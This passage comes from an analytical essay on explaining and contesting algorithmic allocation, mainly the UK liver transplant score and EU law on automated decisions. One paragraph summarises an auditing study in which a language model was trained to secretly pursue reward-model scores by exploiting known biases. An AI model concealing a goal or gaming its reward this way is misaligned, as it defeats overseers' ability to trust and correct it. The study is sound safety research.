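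A patient's wishes are a good reason to override a recommendation about that patient's treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would also let clinicians override advice that conflicts with the clinical context or with their own professional assessment. These grounds work when the choice affects only one patient. When patients compete for an organ, a patient's wishes can justify refusing it but not moving ahead of someone who wants it just as much. "Professional assessment" is also too broad a ground for changing a ranking, because a doctor could cite it for any disagreement with the weights.

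Intuition is a less clear reason to overrule the system. Three of the patients and two of the cardiologists interviewed thought that doctors should be able to do so on a gut feeling. An experienced doctor's unease is a good reason to examine a patient again, and the examination may reveal a fact that the system lacked. Drogt and colleagues warn, however, that intuitions can reflect biases about how heart disease appears in different patients. If a second examination finds nothing, a doctor who still feels that one patient deserves the organ more is applying another private weight.

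Reviewers can disguise their reasons for an override, for instance by calling a patient "sicker than the score suggests" when they really object to the weight on urgency. Requiring written reasons helps, especially if someone checks whether the overrides keep favouring the same kinds of patient. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides for bias. But if reviewers must write reasons only when they disagree, busy reviewers will tend to agree. An institution should therefore also ask them to justify a random sample of the results they accepted.

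### Nominal review in European law

European Union law already limits how far an institution can rely on token human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

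Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities state that an institution cannot avoid making "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee approve every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the information behind the score, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

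The judgment concerned a forecast of repayment, and the Court set no numerical threshold for reliance on it. The Court's reasoning should also apply to a utility function whose ranking reviewers almost always accept. Calling the function "advisory" would not be enough to exempt it, and records of how often reviewers depart from its ranking could become important evidence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, recognize the danger of relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that the Act treats oversight mainly as a feature of the system. For example, a hospital could buy software with a working override and still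 leave its doctors no time to use it.

Some learned utility functions may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A committee's published list of weights may be such a system, but a reward model with thousands of internal features clearly is not. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not it involves AI.

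The Act's high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU who want to challenge a nominal review will have to rely mainly on Article 22.

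## Opacity and what an explanation must show

A patient who wants to contest a ranking must first find out what produced it. Opacity prevents the people a system affects, and sometimes those who run it, from seeing what values it encodes and why it ranked the options as it did. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) summarizes three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell described in 2016. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, as SCHUFA did with the weights behind its credit scores. People may lack the technical knowledge to follow the documents they receive. A model may also be too complex for even specialists to understand, as reward models with thousands of internal features usually are.

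Scores with published weights can be opaque in another way, because nobody can tell from the weights alone how they will affect patients. Anyone could read the American lung score's points for blood type in March 2023, but the harm to type O patients appeared only in the transplant figures. Likewise, distance seemed to account for 81 per cent of the old lung rules only because the calculation included journeys almost no surgeon would attempt. A weight's effect depends on how the attributes vary among the people waiting, so someone has to simulate the results or wait for them.

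### How the British liver score works

Since March 20, 2018, the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked most adults in the United Kingdom waiting for a liver from a donor who died of a brain injury. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, considered three goals for the scheme. The first was to keep deaths on the waiting list low by giving livers to the sickest patients. The second was to maximize survival after transplant by giving livers to the patients likely to live longest afterwards. The organization chose the third, a mixture of the two, which gives each liver to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

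When a liver becomes available, a computer makes two estimates for every compatible patient. M2 is how much of the next five years the patient would live, on average, with that liver. M1 is how much of the same five years they would live without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference:

score = M2 − M1

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The estimates use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

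The liver score is not strictly a learned utility function, because statisticians fitted its formulas to records of how long earlier patients had lived, not to anyone's preferences. But it does contain a trade-off, since a day of life gained within the next five years counts the same for everybody and a day gained after that isn't counted. Nobody could find this trade-off by reading the list of 28 variables, because it comes from the choice of what to predict.

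### Why the five-year limit hurt younger patients

Modelling based on the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh gives an idea of the effect. The two age groups in the table were equally ill by an older measure of severity, based on blood tests. The figures are medians, so subtracting one from another doesn't give an exact difference.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
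| Predicted days alive with a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Most recipients, whatever their age, live through nearly all of the five years (1,826 days), so M2 differs by only 26 days between the groups, while M1 differs by 598. Almost all of the older patients' advantage comes from the prediction that they would die sooner without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a score supposed to measure benefit mostly measures need.

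Suppose a transplant would give a 30-year-old another 30 years and a 65-year-old another 12. Without one, each would survive for the median time for their age group, about 2.4 years for the younger patient and 0.7 for the older. The transplant would therefore add nearly 28 years to the younger patient's life and about 11 to the older patient's. Under the score, the younger patient's gain counts as about two years and the older patient's as about three and a half, so the older patient gets the liver.

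NHS Blood and Transplant had said it was ranking patients by benefit. Some people would still choose the older patient because that patient is likely to die first, but this is an argument for ranking by need. The estimates of need may also be wrong, because patients who receive a transplant leave the waiting list and the records don't show how long they would have lived without one.

The designers chose five years because they lacked data for a longer period. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the designers kept the limit anyway. They note that a 2024 paper about the score discusses the limit without mentioning its effect on younger people.

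### Why some cancer patients lost out

The fault that affected patients with liver cancer was harder to see. The score uses one set of formulas for patients with cancer and another for those without, and each set describes how a patient's risk differs from a baseline patient's. NHS Blood and Transplant used a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease as the baseline for the non-cancer formulas and a 57-year-old man with much better liver function for the cancer formulas. Someone who read either set of coefficients might have found nothing odd.

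With everything else equal, the formulas in the UK's liver allocation scheme predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than one without. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to results of this kind in *The Lancet*. The prediction reduced the apparent benefit of a transplant for cancer patients, and for most of the scheme's first three years they rarely received livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

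NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates on October 4, 2022, five months before the *Lancet* critique appeared. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, attributes the change to the scheme's own monitoring. *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) replied to the critics. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the reply argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some of them lower priority, but not using a formula in which having cancer raises predicted survival.

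### What the responsible bodies replied

The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. Meredith had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually found an online calculator and saw how much age mattered. It was built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the *Lancet* critique.

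Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the newspaper that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected such claims, saying that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. The figures show that young patients can get a liver through the score, but judging whether they have a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they had to become. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

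The scheme's defenders could point to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplant did not worsen. The later record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, though the pandemic disrupted part of that period. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that any improvement came from measuring need better or from sharing livers nationally, since the estimates of survival after transplant barely affect the ranking.

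A committee reviewed the scheme in 2025. The seven patient groups told it the weight of each variable was unclear, and asked for an independent check of the calculation and for quality of life to count. In September PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, described the committee's draft recommendations in *NLOS*, which included a score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a calculator that patients could use and an appeals process. The committee also acknowledged in the draft that some changes agreed earlier had never taken effect.

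In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, apparently the co-author of the *Lancet* critique, would lead the next phase with Lisa Mumford. Manas gave no start date for a new score, so the old one was still in use at the start of 2026.

### Four questions a patient may ask

An explanation could have covered why Meredith ranked where she did, why the score had those weights, whose answers produced them, or who approved them. The usual methods for explaining a model address only her place in the ranking.

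| Question | Do explanation methods answer it? | What a public record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Why this ranking? | Yes, exactly for a weighted sum and often only roughly for a neural network | A calculator that runs the real score on a patient's own data |
| Why these weights? | No | The alternatives, their simulated effects on each group, and the reasons for the choice |
| Whose answers produced them? | No | Who took part, what they had to answer, and how analysts combined the answers |
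| Who approved them? | No | The body, the date, the vote and the objections it overruled |

The terms of a weighted sum show how it reached its result. In the earlier example of two lung patients, the nearby patient gained 6.0 points from distance and lost 4.7 on urgency, which accounts for the lead of 1.3. Explaining a neural network requires a second, simpler model. One common method, called LIME, changes a case slightly many times, records how the network's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Hildt warns that such approximations may misrepresent the original model. One study she describes used LIME to explain three networks that predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82 per cent. LIME identified some brain regions as important to all three networks, and others that differed from one network to the next. The networks may have relied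 on different regions, or LIME may have identified some regions wrongly, and a patient could not tell which.

A calculator avoids this problem because it runs the real model. Meredith could enter a different age and see how her score changes without understanding the formula. This works for complex models too, provided the owner lets people use them.

None of these methods can show whether a weight is justified. Suppose a hospital applied one of them to the intensive care function that counted age twice. The explanation would correctly show how many points a patient had lost because of age, but not that this was twice what anyone had intended.

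For the liver score, the remaining questions have only partial answers. The available data were the main reason for the five-year limit. No one derived the weights from stated preferences, although patient groups commented on the plans. Responsibility for approval is easier to trace. The Liver Advisory Group wrote the allocation policy, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) names the internal group that now approves such policies. A patient could identify the committees but could not find out why they accepted a limit that patients had warned them about.

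A useful record would therefore begin with what the score predicts or rewards, over what period, and what it leaves out. It would express the weights as trade-offs, such as how many miles count as much as one point of survival, and give simulated results by age, diagnosis and blood type. Since many functions can fit the same choices, analysts should report which patients' rankings would change under other functions that fit about as well.

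The record also needs a log of changes. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced what NHS Blood and Transplant calls an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared on the lists of candidates. In May 2023, after discussions among the scheme's overseers, the organization set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer formulas, although the statistical analysis had found it significant. The organization may have had a good reason, but patients in hospital at the time would have wanted to know it.

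### Whether high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, that institutions should stop relying on explanations added afterwards. In outline:

1. People need to know how a high-stakes decision was really reached.
2. An explanation added to a black box can only approximate it, so some explanations will be wrong.
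3. When the data consist of meaningful attributes, a model that people can follow directly is usually about as accurate.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use models of that kind.

Rudin supports the second premise by pointing out that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. One of her examples for the third premise is a rule that predicts rearrest in Florida from only age, sex and the number of past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that may use more than 130 pieces of information.

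The third premise is persuasive for functions with few attributes. In the heart survey, for example, a weighted sum predicted people's answers slightly better than language models did. The premise is less persuasive for reward models, because nobody has a short list of attributes that captures what makes a response good.

Even where Rudin's argument holds, a readable model may still optimize the wrong objective. The liver score uses ordinary regression formulas, which Rudin would count as interpretable in principle, though 28 variables are more than most people can keep in mind. Anyone could inspect the coefficients, but they would not have revealed the effect of the five-year limit or the odd predictions about cancer. Rudin's argument is a strong reason to prefer a readable model to an unreadable one that performs equally well, but it doesn't remove the need to check how the model affects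 each group of patients.

Experiments also give little reason to think that seeing how a model works will help people notice its faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers thought the extra detail had distracted these participants.

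In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of AI advice on 457 American clinicians. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. In the hiring and lending experiment, seeing a program's priorities did not protect professionals from the program's bias either.

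Specialists with more access can do better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to secretly pursue high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. The investigators were experts who knew that something was wrong, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors access than for giving patients explanations. Investigation also revealed the liver score's faults. A patient group examined the time limit, Meredith tried out a calculator, and researchers compared predictions for different kinds of patient.

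### The kidney exchange reply

Some people have a relative who would give them a kidney but is not a match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps, in which each patient receives a kidney from another patient's relative. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that exchanges once used simple rules that clinicians understood and now use optimization software that they cannot follow. The transplant community accepted the software because it performed better, after extensive testing had built trust. So a high-stakes system can apparently be opaque and still deserve support.

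A small example shows why the software performs better. Suppose four patients have willing relatives, and the possible swaps are between patients 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. A coordinator who arranges the first swap to come up might match 2 with 3, leaving 1 and 4 without a kidney. The software would match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so all four would get one. With hundreds of patients, no clinician could follow the search for the best combination. But the goal is easy to state, and anyone with the medical data can check that each proposed swap is compatible and count the transplants.

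Clinicians cannot follow the search, but that matters much less than not knowing what it is meant to find. The reply is therefore convincing for optimization methods but does little to defend hidden weights. Exchanges also involve value judgements that need explaining, such as how much priority to give a child. If only the first two swaps were possible, patient 2 could be matched with patient 1 or patient 3, and a tie-breaking rule would decide who missed out. Patients could reasonably ask to see that rule even if they never saw the search.

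Anagnostides and colleagues do not recommend opacity in general, and they warn that clinicians may fall back on worse practices if they distrust the rules used to evaluate them. A trial in Copenhagen, which Hildt describes, suggests that good performance may not be enough when people have to act on the result. A program that gave no explanations listened to emergency calls and recognized cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers did, and it missed fewer. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those working without them. The dispatchers may have ignored a program they could not question, or its many false alarms may have put them off, but the trial did not test these possibilities.

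### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of complex models also reply that it is a double standard to demand full explanations from software but not from doctors, whose reasoning cannot be observed directly either. Goldberg's psychologists did not apply their own weights consistently, and the reasons people give for a choice may not be the ones that led them to it. The philosopher Alex John London made a related point in 2019 about medicine as a whole, where doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work.

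A doctor can trust a forecast that nobody understands if it has proved accurate for similar patients, just as trials can justify a drug whose mechanism is unknown. This argument works less well for trade-offs, because there is no outcome to check them against, so if nobody can say what a utility function values, there is little basis for judging it.

A surgeon can answer follow-up questions, and although the answers may be incomplete, a colleague or a court can test them against the surgeon's other decisions. A national score also applies the same hidden priorities everywhere, whereas surgeons' priorities vary. If surgeons are too opaque, that is a reason to ask them for better records, but it doesn't justify choosing an opaque function when a readable one is available.

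### What European law requires

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

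The Court also limited companies' ability to withhold information as a trade secret. A company that claims this protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure in cases that involve a trade secret.

This judgment helps a person find out why they received a particular result. If they learn how different data would have changed the result, they can also tell roughly how much each weight mattered in their case. But the right to an explanation does not cover the choice of weights. A credit agency could fully explain that two recent changes of address had lowered someone's score by 30 points without justifying that number or saying who had approved it. The right also depends on the decision being automated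 under Article 22, so it may not apply where a reviewer actually makes the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects them. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made it. The right covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties for the listed uses to December 2027. The "main elements" of a decision might include the most important weights, but the article does not require anyone to justify them.

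Neither right would have helped Meredith much. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, and British courts may consider EU judgments made since 2020 but need not follow them. The Equality Act 2010 is more relevant to the choice of weights, because it requires British public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different ages. A court could ask whether NHS Blood and Transplant had properly considered younger patients when it adopted the five-year limit, and the warning from 2015 would be relevant evidence. If it had not, the court could order the organization to reconsider, but would not choose a new limit.
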